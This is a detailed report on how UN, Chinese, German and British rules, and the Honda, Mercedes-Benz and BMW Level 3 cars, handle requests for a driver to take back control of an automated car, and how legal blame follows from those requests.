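The two rules also cover cars that hand control back to a person, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* described them as rules for "fully autonomous" systems. The guidance calls a feature ADSF-1 if it relies on a "fallback user", the Level 3 driver's role, and ADSF-2 if it does not. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed wording under which both kinds, when leaving their operational design domain, must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. That would be a stricter requirement for Level 3 cars than the one set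 by the carmakers' consortium, which did not require Level 3 sensing to find a "safe harbor".

The main change is in how a manufacturer proves that its car is acceptable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the UN forum the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. For a takeover request, the manufacturer would therefore defend its own timing and signals with evidence. The drafts still contain some figures, including a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on the fallback.

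The clauses on users are more general than those of Regulation 157. One covers what the car shows while the system is driving. In May 2026, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed guidance on this clause, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They read it as requiring the car to continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting, warning lamps or a change of colour on the dashboard, and to show, where applicable, that it has adapted its performance. This could include a message that the car has slowed down because its sensors detect less in rain, which Regulation 157 does not list.

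Another clause deals with whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. The working group accepted an explanation that divides this area into seven zones: the windscreen, two side windows, three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may have to look at only one zone or at several. This is more flexible than Regulation 157's test at takeover, and probably more sensible, since a driver about to take charge of a lane change needs to check the mirrors as well as the road ahead. It also means two manufacturers could require drivers to look in quite different places before their cars hand over control.

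The guidance does not add obligations. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a version in September 2026, and a revised text went to the forum in November, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Final adoption is due later, so some of these interpretations could still change.

### China's standard

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and the industry ministry published it on 4 August. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027, but does not cover automated parking. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. China had already given two Level 3 models conditional market access in 2025.

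*L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Beijing Business Today report, describes the parts of the rules that concern drivers. The car must indicate whether the system is ready, active or switching off. At Level 3, it must also monitor whether the driver can take over. The manufacturer must clearly tell users the level of automation, the system's capabilities, limitations and control strategy, and how the user's role changes. Besides the manual, it can use its website and the car's display.

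The Chinese duties on this list concern what the driver knows before setting off, whereas the warning signals in Regulation 157 come during the drive. A picture of hands on a wheel is of little help to a driver who never understood that they might have to take over. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* adds that the standard covers user training. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would go further and require manufacturers to train owners, supply understandable manuals and videos, and disclose truthfully where the system can operate. The economist Pan Helin, whom the newspaper interviewed, expects the standard to end exaggerated marketing. If it does, it may help reduce the false beliefs about self-driving cars that Harms and others found among European consumers.

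But telling people about the system's limitations is much easier than making sure they understand them. A manufacturer can put an accurate list on a website that few owners will visit, and a person who borrows the car has probably not had the training. A short explanation on the car's screen before first use would reach more drivers, provided each new driver sees it.

China helped draft the global regulation and built on it. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported the ministry's plan to add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, along with stronger duties on training and information to prevent misuse. Under the Chinese standard, inspectors examine a safety file and the manufacturer's safety management, and an independent laboratory then runs tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The system must drive at least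 as safely as a qualified, attentive driver, but this benchmark doesn't set a standard for its warnings.

The February 2026 draft was close to Regulation 157 on what happens when the driver doesn't respond to a request. It required the driver to respond promptly and, failing that, the system to reduce the risk by itself (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The final standard also sets requirements for when a minimal risk strategy begins and how the car carries it out. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers recording and took effect in January 2026. In September, China's Supreme People's Court said that courts may order manufacturers to produce true and complete records when these are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

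### Reasons and confidence

Regulation 157 does not require the car to tell the driver the reason for a takeover request. Explanatory text alongside the picture of hands and a wheel is optional. The car must still log the type of reason, so an investigator can later read that a request followed a system failure, even though the driver may have seen only the picture.

The log's categories would not make good messages as they stand, because "unplanned event" covers both fog and a fallen load, which call for different reactions. Still, a car that has recognised roadworks could tell the driver, who would then know where to look. Omitting the reason also matters for blame. A driver who sees the standard picture knows that they must take over, but may not know what the situation will then require. If they take the wheel promptly and steer into a lane that is about to close, it is hard to say that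 they ignored the car's message.

The required signals don't include a measure of the system's confidence either. A car under Regulation 157 checks itself continuously and must lower its top speed when its sensors' range shrinks. The driver may feel the car slowing without learning that a takeover request has become more likely. Regulators had some reason for caution, because there is no agreed scale for a system's confidence, and a constantly changing gauge would encourage drivers either to ignore it or to watch it constantly, which would return them to something like Level 2 supervision.

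The list also does not include a countdown. The driver learns that the request is urgent, and after four seconds that it is more urgent, but the car does not have to indicate how much time is left.

### Fixed signals or a safety case

Fixed signals work the same way in every car that has them. Someone who hires an unfamiliar model will see a picture of hands and a wheel when they need to take over, and will normally have at least ten seconds to do so. Fixed times also help after a crash, because an investigator can compare the car's log with the regulation to see whether the car began its stop too soon. With a safety case, the investigator must first find out what the manufacturer promised.

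Regulation 157 could prescribe so much detail because it covers only one kind of road, with no pedestrians or crossing traffic. A general rule for automated driving also has to deal with situations such as a police officer directing the car down a side street. British guidance proposed for the 2026 rules would let a feature with a fallback user respond to such an instruction by transferring control. The officer might use lights, a siren, a written sign or a loudspeaker, and one fixed sequence of warnings is unlikely to suit every case.

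A design can also comply with fixed rules and still confuse people. In principle, it is better to use a safety case to assess whether drivers actually take over safely, but how convincing the result is depends on the tests. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance saying that test participants should reflect the range of likely users and should not all be engineers. It also encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. However, another Commission proposal changed the guidance on testing the fallback response, removing references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number.

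The number of participants in a trial matters because failures to respond should be rare. If all 20 people in a trial take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 participants with no failures. A manufacturer that tested 20 people could write a well-structured safety case and still know little about how often its customers would fail to take over.

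The two approaches overlap. Regulation 157 allows other visual designs if the manufacturer can show that drivers perceive them equally well, and it requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition in addition to its fixed numbers. It would make sense for every car to share a small core: the sign that the system is driving, the picture that means "take over", a minimum warning time and the log. Manufacturers could then use the safety case to justify whatever they add, including reasons and estimates of confidence. If each manufacturer also designed its own core, drivers would have to learn new signals with every car.

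### Questions left for later

The UN working group has listed the issues it still wants to settle, and several concern the driver directly. It left remote assistance out of the first versions of its rules, and it wants to amend or improve the provisions on deactivating the system, recording data and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. In April its experts also advised leaving out an explanation of how the fallback differs between cars with and without a fallback user, because the group had not fully explored the matter. China's new standard does cover remote assistance, according to TechNode.

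The transition to driver assistance is probably the most contentious of these. Regulation 157 forbids the car from making it automatically, but in December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed permitting a fallback to assisted driving, as GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* records. Assistance might well help a driver who has just looked up from a book to steer better. But the driver might also feel the wheel moving, conclude that the car is still in charge and go back to the book, despite now having a Level 2 driver's duties. A car that made this transition would need an unmistakable signal that the driver is now driving, with assistance.

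In November, Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments. They plan to have the first drafts ready by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, at least a year after the first cars could gain approval under Regulation 185.

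## How German and British law tie blame to the takeover request

UN Regulation 157 sets out what a car must show its driver and how long it must keep driving, but national law determines who is responsible for a crash if the driver does nothing. Germany has had rules for Level 3 drivers since June 2017, several years before anyone there could buy a Level 3 car. Britain passed an Act in May 2024 that is more favourable to the driver, but the relevant parts have yet to take effect.

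### The German driver

The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, says that Level 3 driving was unlawful in Germany, or at least of doubtful legality, until the 2017 reform, because the driver turned to other things during the trip. The amended Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, permits it as long as the driver uses the function as intended.

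Section 1a requires the car to drive itself and obey the traffic rules, and to let the driver override it or switch it off at any time. The car must recognise when the driver has to take over and signal this in good time, by light, sound, touch or some other perceptible means. It must also alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the system description, in which the manufacturer makes a binding declaration that the car meets all these conditions.

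Section 1b deals with the person at the wheel. The driver may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, roughly "ready to perceive", so as to be able to take over at any time. The driver must do so without delay in two situations:

- the system asks for it;
- the driver recognises, or obvious circumstances mean that the driver must recognise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

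In German law, "without delay" (*unverzüglich*) means without culpable hesitation, so drivers get the time a conscientious person would need. According to a Bundestag paper on the reform, ordinary driver assistance does not meet the conditions for turning away from driving, and doing so while using it can still count as negligence. Reading email at 100 km/h may therefore be lawful or negligent, depending on which system the dashboard shows is active.

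Under German law, whoever switches the system on remains the driver even while the car is steering, as the reinsurer Gen Re points out in *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way*. Drivers therefore get no immunity. If something goes wrong, their defence is that they did only what section 1b allows.

In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016), the German consumer federation vzbv criticized the draft Act for not defining when a takeover request was timely or what counted as intended use. It also wanted the law to prescribe technical measures against misuse. The Act still gives no figure in seconds, but Regulation 157 now sets a ten-second minimum for the cars it covers. Intended use still depends on the manufacturer's description, so the extent of a driver's duty depends partly on a document the driver may never have read.

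### German damages and data

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the car causes, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays, so a victim does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver was at fault. *The new German bill on automated vehicles*, a conference paper, explains that the reform kept this arrangement, so driver and keeper both remain liable in automated mode. The reform doubled the ceiling on strict liability for automated driving, to €10 million for personal injury, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*.

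The driver's own liability depends on fault, which German law presumes unless the driver disproves it. Someone who was lawfully reading when the car hit a lorry without warning the driver should be able to show they were not at fault. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the manufacturer, but it has to show that the car was defective.

Because of such disputes, section 63a requires the car to store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. The authorities that punish traffic offences can ask for the data. After a crash, the keeper must also arrange for the data to be given to anyone who needs it to pursue or resist a claim. The normal storage period is six months, or three years if the car was in a crash.

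These entries can disprove a driver's false claim that the system was on, or a manufacturer's false claim that the car had asked the driver to take over. They are much less useful for judging whether the driver met the duty to react to obvious circumstances. If the car never detected a problem, the record has no entry for it, and a court would have to rely on witnesses or other data to determine what the driver could have noticed.

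### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A feature that depends on a vigilant driver therefore does not qualify. Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual responsible for how it drives.

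The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" once an authorised feature of this type is switched on. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. This immunity can continue after the car hands back control. If the car drifts towards a barrier and hands over half a second before it hits, the user is still immune, provided they then drove at least as well as one could expect of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances.

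When the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, a transition period begins. The immunity lasts until that period ends. Under section 7, the transport secretary must, as far as is reasonably practicable, set requirements for both the demand and the period. Anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled people. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it, and the car must keep driving safely until the period ends. The car then signals that the period has ended, and must deal safely with a driver who has still not responded.

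Users also lose their immunity in some situations unrelated to a takeover request. They are responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is left if they choose to get out and leave it there. The immunity also does not cover someone who tampers with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised, or who knows that somebody else has done so. Users stay immune if a software error switches the feature on in the wrong place, or if they rely on an authorisation that the government has just withdrawn and could not reasonably have known.

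For other purposes the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. According to the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the user must hold a licence, be sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a demand to take over, but they may not use a mobile phone.

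Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victims if the car caused the crash while driving itself. The Department for Transport notes that the victims may include the person who would otherwise have been driving. German strict liability, by contrast, generally does not cover the driver's own injuries. The British insurer can then recover its costs from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. It may pay less to an injured person who contributed to the crash, such as an owner who had not installed an update.

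Section 51, however, puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the immunity. They must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and that the offence did not come after a proper demand had expired. A driver who says the car never asked them to take over must therefore show that this is probably true, and the best evidence will be in the car's records. The Act lets the government require companies to share data, and mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as recipients, but not the accused driver. The regulations should include the driver too.

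### What is in force in Britain

British drivers cannot rely on the user-in-charge immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* until the sections that grant it take effect. In June 2026, the Act's official text still included provisions that were not in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation, including the authorisation of cars, in the second half of 2027.

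A few other parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have started. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Permits for automated taxi and bus services followed on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies may not describe a car to British buyers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such.

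In its call for evidence, which closed in March 2026, the department asked whether the law should state a minimum transition period, as Regulation 157 does, or leave it to the manufacturer's safety case. It also asked whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user, whether all makes should use the same interface, and whether users need training or repeated tests. The government had not responded by late July. According to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*, it had planned to consult again on the drafted framework in the second half of the year.

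Another consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), ran from June to September and covered the draft principles for judging whether a car drives safely enough. The department proposes holding the car to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. But the principles do not cover the handover to the user-in-charge, which the department leaves to the wider framework. This leaves the length of the transition period, on which a driver's criminal liability will depend, among the least settled parts of the British scheme.

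### Three examples

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while its driver reads, and it crashes. The British column shows how the law would apply with the Act fully in force.

| What happened | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The driver ignored a clear request | Breach of duty once the driver has hesitated culpably | Immune until the transition period ends, then normally not |
| The driver could not perceive the request | No breach, unless the driver was to blame for not perceiving it | Still immune if the request fell short of the requirements |
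| No request came, but there was thick smoke ahead | Breach if the driver noticed, or the smoke was obvious | Still immune, even if the driver saw the smoke |

In the first example, German and British law can treat the driver differently for several seconds. Suppose the transition period is ten seconds and the car crashes after six. Under British law, the driver is immune because the car was supposed to keep driving safely for the full ten seconds. A German court could find that a conscientious person would have taken the wheel within five seconds, but it would still have to decide whether taking over would have prevented the crash.

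If the crash comes after twelve seconds, both drivers risk being held responsible. The British driver has a defence only if the car caused the crash by breaching its duty to deal safely with the driver's failure to respond, for example by stopping in a way its authorisation did not allow. The accused has a lighter burden here, because once they produce enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

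A driver may be unable to perceive a request because the car is faulty or because of something about the driver. If the speaker, the display and the vibrating seat have all failed, the driver is not to blame under either law. A driver who has fallen asleep can be blamed under both, since German drivers must stay ready to perceive a request and British users must stay awake. A sudden faint is a harder case because the two laws use different tests. Under German law, blame depends on whether the driver was at fault, and someone who faints without warning is not. The British exception depends on whether the car issued a proper demand and the time ran out, and both can happen while the driver is unconscious. That driver would have to rely on the general defences of criminal law.

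The disagreement is sharpest in the smoke case. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge has no duty to intervene unless the car asks, so someone who looks up, sees a wall of smoke and goes back to their book commits no driving offence if the car then hits something. They had both control and knowledge, so most people would blame them morally. A user who takes the wheel gives up some of the protection in section 47, because a court may then examine how well they drove. The Act thus makes it legally safer to do nothing, though few users will be thinking about the law as they approach the smoke.

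### What is obvious to someone who is not looking?

German law avoids that result, but its duty to react to obvious circumstances creates another problem. The law firm Gleiss Lutz classes this duty among the driver's duties "to monitor the vehicle". If that is right, section 1b undermines its own permission for drivers to turn their attention away from traffic. A driver who has to notice whatever is obvious through the windscreen must keep looking through it, as at Level 2.

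The usual reply is that the duty covers only what a driver who remains perceptive would notice. Taken literally, this is circular. Section 1b requires drivers to be perceptive enough to fulfil their duties, including noticing obvious circumstances, but under this reply a circumstance is obvious only if a perceptive driver would notice it.

The difficulty can be resolved by starting from the driver's permission to turn away from the traffic. Given that permission, a circumstance isn't obvious merely because someone watching the traffic would have seen it. It must be something a person who is reading could not help noticing, such as other drivers sounding their horns, hard braking for no apparent reason, a smell of burning, or a cabin that suddenly goes dark. On this reading, the duty is defensible and not much wider than SAE's "evident vehicle malfunction".

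Section 1b also applies differently to different kinds of smoke. A bank of smoke 200 metres ahead under a clear sky is obvious to anyone who looks up, but a driver who is reading has no reason to. At 130 km/h the car reaches it in about five and a half seconds. By the time the driver smells the smoke, the car is inside it, and the duty to take over begins just when a startled person is least likely to drive well. The car's radar may still be working, but Section 1b makes no exception for a driver who would do better to let the car stop by itself.

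Even if the smoke is obvious, the driver must also be able to tell that the system can no longer be used as intended, which requires knowing something about its limits. Drivers whose car has always requested a takeover in good time may reasonably conclude, when it makes no request, that it can handle the situation. An experiment with silent failures can measure how often people notice them, but a court must still decide whether a particular driver should have noticed. Judges will usually review the event afterwards, perhaps on video, with their attention already on the smoke.

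The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, holds that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. German law does not meet that standard, because the driver has duties throughout. British law meets it until the transition period ends. After that, the user can be prosecuted for what happens, even though the car may still be steering and braking itself to a stop.

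The FIA's principle is sound for the driving itself, since a person who is not steering does not control how the car brakes. As a complete rule, it would let people ignore takeover requests without legal penalty, and if more of them did so, more cars would stop in motorway lanes. A better rule would make it a separate offence for the user to fail to respond to a request they could perceive and had time to act on, and would hold the company behind the system responsible for how the car drove until somebody took over.

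## What the Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW Level 3 cars told their drivers

By August 2025 three carmakers had offered Level 3 cars to customers. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a report for Virginia Tech, compared them. All three systems worked on motorways, mostly in slow traffic, and the driver could watch videos on the car's own screen. If the driver ignored a takeover request, the car stopped by itself.

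| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022; later California and Nevada | Germany, 2024 |
| Models | Legend | S-Class, EQS | 7 Series |
| Top speed | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph in the US | 60 km/h |
| How Level 3 starts | Automatically, from hands-off assistance | Driver presses a button | Driver presses a button |
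| Time to respond to a request | Undisclosed | Up to 10 seconds | Unstated, probably up to 10 seconds |
| If nobody responds | Stops, on the shoulder if possible | Stops in its lane | Stops in its lane |

### Honda's automatic switch

The driver of a Honda Legend did not switch Level 3 on. According to the press pack that Honda (2021) issued at the launch, the driver first used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with hands on the wheel. When conditions allowed, the car took over the steering and the driver could let go, but this was still Level 2 and the driver had to watch the road. If the car then met a traffic jam, slowed to about 30 km/h and had vehicles in front and behind, it changed to Level 3 by itself. (Hua and colleagues describe the change in one place as automatic and in another as the result of a button press. Honda's own account supports the first.)

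The Honda's steering-wheel light was already blue during hands-off assistance. At Level 3, lights above the navigation screen and on the glovebox also turned blue, and a sound drew attention to the change. On its page *Traffic Jam Pilot*, Honda translates the message on the instrument display as "Traffic Jam Pilot is activated. Please pay attention to the area around the meters."

When the jam cleared, Honda's car sounded a warning, turned all the lights orange, and showed a message on both the instrument display and the navigation screen that Traffic Jam Pilot had ended and the driver should drive. If the driver did nothing, the car made the alarm louder, changed the text to "Please drive yourself", and tugged at the seat belt. It then switched on the hazard lights, sounded the horn and slowed to a stop, changing lanes towards the shoulder if there was one and the situation permitted.

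The first of these messages inaccurately described the function as having ended, although the car would still repeat its warnings and, if necessary, stop. Exaggerating the urgency probably does little harm at 50 km/h, but a driver who thinks nobody is steering may grab the wheel before looking at the road.

When the driver took over, the Honda went back to cruise control and lane keeping rather than to manual driving, and could then offer hands-off assistance again. UN Regulation 157 rules out this kind of automatic switch, but Honda announced the car's approval in Japan in November 2020, before the regulation took effect. Within one traffic jam, a driver could go from watching the road to watching television and back, with hands off the wheel for much of the time.

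### Mercedes-Benz's lights and messages

Drive Pilot's driver had to ask for Level 3 by pressing one of two buttons on the steering-wheel rim, at the ten and two o'clock positions. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for American cars, gives the lights on the wheel these meanings:

| Light | Meaning | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| White, on the buttons | Drive Pilot is available | Driver |
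| Pulsating turquoise | Drive Pilot is starting | Driver |
| Steady turquoise | Drive Pilot is active | System |
| Yellow | The approved stretch ends soon | System |
| Pulsating red | Take over, or activation has failed | System until the driver takes over; driver if activation failed |
| Flashing turquoise | The driver has switched Drive Pilot off | Driver |

Pulsating and flashing turquoise lights look similar and have nearly opposite meanings, but confusing them is fairly harmless because the driver is in charge in both cases. Only a steady turquoise light means the driver can do something else. Mercedes-Benz states this almost as plainly in a one-page key, *Steering Wheel Light Information*.

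The system could take several seconds to start while the car adjusted its distance from the vehicle ahead and centred itself in the lane. The display then showed a message that the system was active and that the driver must remain available, according to the safety report Mercedes-Benz (2023) published for the American launch. The manual also instructs the driver to confirm this message with a button. This small step is useful because a driver who has confirmed the message cannot easily claim not to have known that the car was driving.

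When the car could foresee a limit, such as a tunnel, it warned the driver in stages. The display showed the remaining distance while the lights were still turquoise. Nearer the limit, the lights and the distance turned yellow, which was the driver's cue to put the laptop away and look at the traffic. If the driver had still not taken over, the lights turned red.

The takeover request consisted of pulsating red lights, an intermittent tone and the words "Take full control of vehicle!". The central screen interrupted whatever the driver was watching. If the driver did not respond, the tones came faster and the seat belt tightened. After ten seconds at most, the car braked briefly as a last warning, switched on its hazard lights and slowed to a standstill. The display also showed that the car had begun an emergency stop, which the driver could still cancel by taking control. Once stationary,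 the car applied the parking brake, unlocked the doors and, if possible, called the Mercedes-Benz emergency centre.

Mercedes-Benz used yellow to mean "get ready", and Honda used orange to mean "drive now". A driver used to the Mercedes-Benz might read Honda's orange signal as less urgent than it was, at least until they noticed the sound and the text.

### BMW's two hands-off modes

BMW announced its system in November 2023, for delivery from March 2024. Symbols behind the steering wheel showed whether Level 3 was available, and a button on the wheel started it. According to Hua and colleagues, the car then notified the driver that it had taken over, and turquoise lights came on along both sides of the rim. Visual and acoustic signals prompted the driver to take back control. If the driver did not respond, the car came to a controlled stop.

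The 7 Series also had BMW's Highway Assistant, a Level 2 function for speeds up to 130 km/h. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel in both modes, but could look away from the road only at Level 3. Honda's Legend had paired hands-off Level 2 with Level 3 three years before BMW presented the combination as a first, though the Legend's Level 3 worked only up to 50 km/h.

Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is dangerous, because a driver who reads email at Level 2 leaves nobody watching the road. The opposite mistake only loses the driver some free time. A motorway commute offers many chances to make the dangerous one. Suppose traffic slows from 110 to 40 km/h, the driver presses the Level 3 button and starts an email, and ten minutes later the jam clears. The driver takes over, switches on the Highway Assistant and lets go of the wheel again. The car is steering itself as before, but the Highway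 Assistant is a Level 2 system, so finishing the email would now be a breach of duty.

BMW's safeguards included the separate button, the turquoise lights and a camera that continuously checked the driver's attention at Level 2. When the car suggested a lane change in Level 2 mode, the driver could approve it by looking in the exterior mirror, which at least meant the driver was looking toward the traffic at the moment of approval.

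Mercedes-Benz relied more openly on colour. Its designers chose turquoise for Level 3 and bright green for Level 2. They also used lights on the steering-wheel rim at Level 3 to reinforce the difference, which was wise because turquoise and green look similar.

Honda instead used colour to show whether the driver had to hold the wheel. The instrument display was green when they did and blue when they could let go, so hands-off Level 2 and Level 3 shared a colour. The colour therefore didn't show whether the driver had to watch the road, on which responsibility for a crash mostly depends. Honda used extra lights and text to distinguish the two modes. At Level 2, the text was a request to check that the surroundings were safe while the system steered. The light above the navigation screen was well placed for a driver watching television on it, but the driver had to know that one blue light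 meant "keep watching" and several meant "you may look away". Mercedes-Benz's scheme seems better on this point. Neither company's account includes a test of how often drivers mistook one mode for the other.

The problem can also arise when a driver leaves Level 3. In the American Mercedes-Benz, switching Drive Pilot off with the button could activate Level 2 steering and distance control if the driver had preselected them. The manual tells drivers to pay special attention to the indicators for these functions.

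### Reasons, confidence and silent failures

Mercedes-Benz's documents differ on whether the car explained its takeover requests. According to the 2023 safety report, the car gave the reason in a visual message, or aloud if the driver asked. In the 2024 manual, the takeover message is only an instruction to take control, and the manual's explanation of it adds only that Drive Pilot has reached its system limits. A driver who had seen the distance to a tunnel counting down already knew the reason. When a request came suddenly, a spoken explanation would have been of little use, because asking for it would have taken up part of the ten seconds the driver had to take over.

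Honda's takeover message told drivers that the function had ended but not why, although the car stored a cause. *Honda LEGEND の トラフィックジャムパイロット における データ記録（DSSADおよびその他）の概要* (九鬼, 2024), a Honda engineer's presentation to Japan's Digital Agency, lists what the recorder kept. The recorder sorted takeover requests into much the same categories as Regulation 157 does. If the car had left its operational design domain, it also logged which type of condition had failed, such as the road or the weather. The screen could have shown some of this, since "Heavy rain" would have taken no longer to read than the message that the function had ended.

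Mercedes-Benz drivers could get much better explanations when Drive Pilot would not start. If the driver pressed the button too early, the car displayed a message with the reason the system was not ready. Other messages were requests to clear a fogged windscreen or move the seat closer to the pedals. These messages are easy to design because the driver is already in control and has time to read them, whereas messages during a takeover have to be briefer.

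None of the three makers describes a display of the system's confidence. Honda's instrument panel drew the lane and the vehicles the car had detected, and Mercedes-Benz's highlighted the vehicle ahead. A driver could notice something missing from the display by comparing it with the view through the windscreen, but that is the monitoring that Level 3 is supposed to make unnecessary.

Mercedes-Benz's distance display came closest to showing drivers how much time they had left. But distance is a poor guide to time in a traffic jam. A kilometre takes one minute at 60 km/h and six minutes at 10 km/h, so a driver who sees the same distance might have time to finish typing a paragraph or might need to stop. The manual doesn't describe a countdown for the final ten seconds.

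Mercedes-Benz admits that in rare cases Drive Pilot may not react when another road user touches the car, and may therefore not prompt the driver to take over. The driver must also take over if there are evident irregularities, and remains responsible for a clear windscreen and suitable lights in fog. Mercedes-Benz stated the duty more broadly for the earlier 60 km/h version, saying that drivers had to be ready to take control when the system prompted them or when circumstances required it. This resembles the German rule on obvious circumstances and leaves the same doubt about what someone watching a film should notice.

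Honda's instructions were harder to reconcile. In its launch announcement, Honda told customers that they could watch television while the system monitored the surroundings, but in a footnote on the same function it told them to drive safely "while paying constant attention to your surroundings". The footnote was a general caution for the whole package of driver aids, most of which did require constant attention. But a driver in a traffic jam could not follow both instructions, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for watching television as Honda had advertised. 九鬼's slides show that Honda also explained points to note to customers when they signed the contract, which was a better opportunity to resolve the conflict.

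### What is known about use and safety

Very little evidence exists on how these cars performed with ordinary drivers. Before launching the Legend with Traffic Jam Pilot, Honda ran about ten million simulated situations and drove test cars for 1.3 million kilometres. From these tests it predicted that the system would halve injury crashes in motorway jams compared with manual driving. Honda planned to build only 100 of the cars, all for lease, which were probably too few to confirm the prediction.

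Mercedes-Benz tested its interface in driving simulators with more than a thousand people, some of whom took part more than once. That is enough people to detect fairly rare failures to respond, but the 2023 report does not state how many people failed to take over or how quickly the others did so.

Hua and colleagues found no crash involving a production Level 3 car in the US regulator's public data up to 13 June 2025. They mention Mercedes-Benz and BMW together, but BMW offered its system only in Germany, so the absence of US crashes is no evidence of its safety. The Mercedes-Benz record is hard to interpret without the distance driven, which is missing. Even a million kilometres without a crash would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of three crashes per million kilometres. Hua and colleagues conclude that little is known about the systems' safety in real traffic.

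The number of takeover requests, drivers' response times and the number of trips that ended in an emergency stop would be more useful for judging an interface than crash counts. An American Drive Pilot car stored the time of every request and every change of control. According to the manual, these data stayed in the car and Mercedes-Benz did not receive them, but a workshop could read them out for the owner or someone with legal authority. This arrangement protects privacy and helps settle disputes about individual crashes, but nobody can learn from thousands of uneventful takeovers unless owners agree to share their records.

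### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped Level 3

Both German makers left Level 3 out of their updated flagships in 2026. Mercedes-Benz removed it from the S-Class for lack of interest, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW followed with the 7 Series. At its annual conference in March, BMW confirmed that demand had been too low to make the system profitable, BMWBlog reported.

BMW's Level 3 option cost €6,000 at launch, which was expensive for what it did. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* cites the cost of lidar and the system's inability to drive at normal motorway speeds. The system also did not work in rain, at roadworks or below 3°C. BMW's newer Level 2 package cost €1,450 in the iX3 and allowed hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz raised its Level 3 limit from 60 to 95 km/h in Germany at the end of 2024, but still dropped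 the option. Its manual for the 60 km/h version lists darkness, low temperatures, tunnels, roadworks and the lack of a suitable vehicle ahead among the conditions that could make Drive Pilot unavailable.

The withdrawals are weak evidence about interface design. Neither company blamed confusing signals or failed takeovers. Price and operating conditions are enough to explain poor sales, and a better light or chime would not have made the system work in the rain. Buyers also cannot judge a takeover request well in a showroom. The interface may still have mattered indirectly, since a system with narrow limits has to interrupt its driver more often, and even a well-designed request disrupts an activity such as watching a film.

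The change is a step back for responsibility. The replacement systems cost less and let drivers take their hands off the wheel at more than twice the maximum speed of BMW's Level 3 system. But drivers remain fully responsible and must again watch the road throughout, a long, dull task that people do badly.

### The market at the end of 2026

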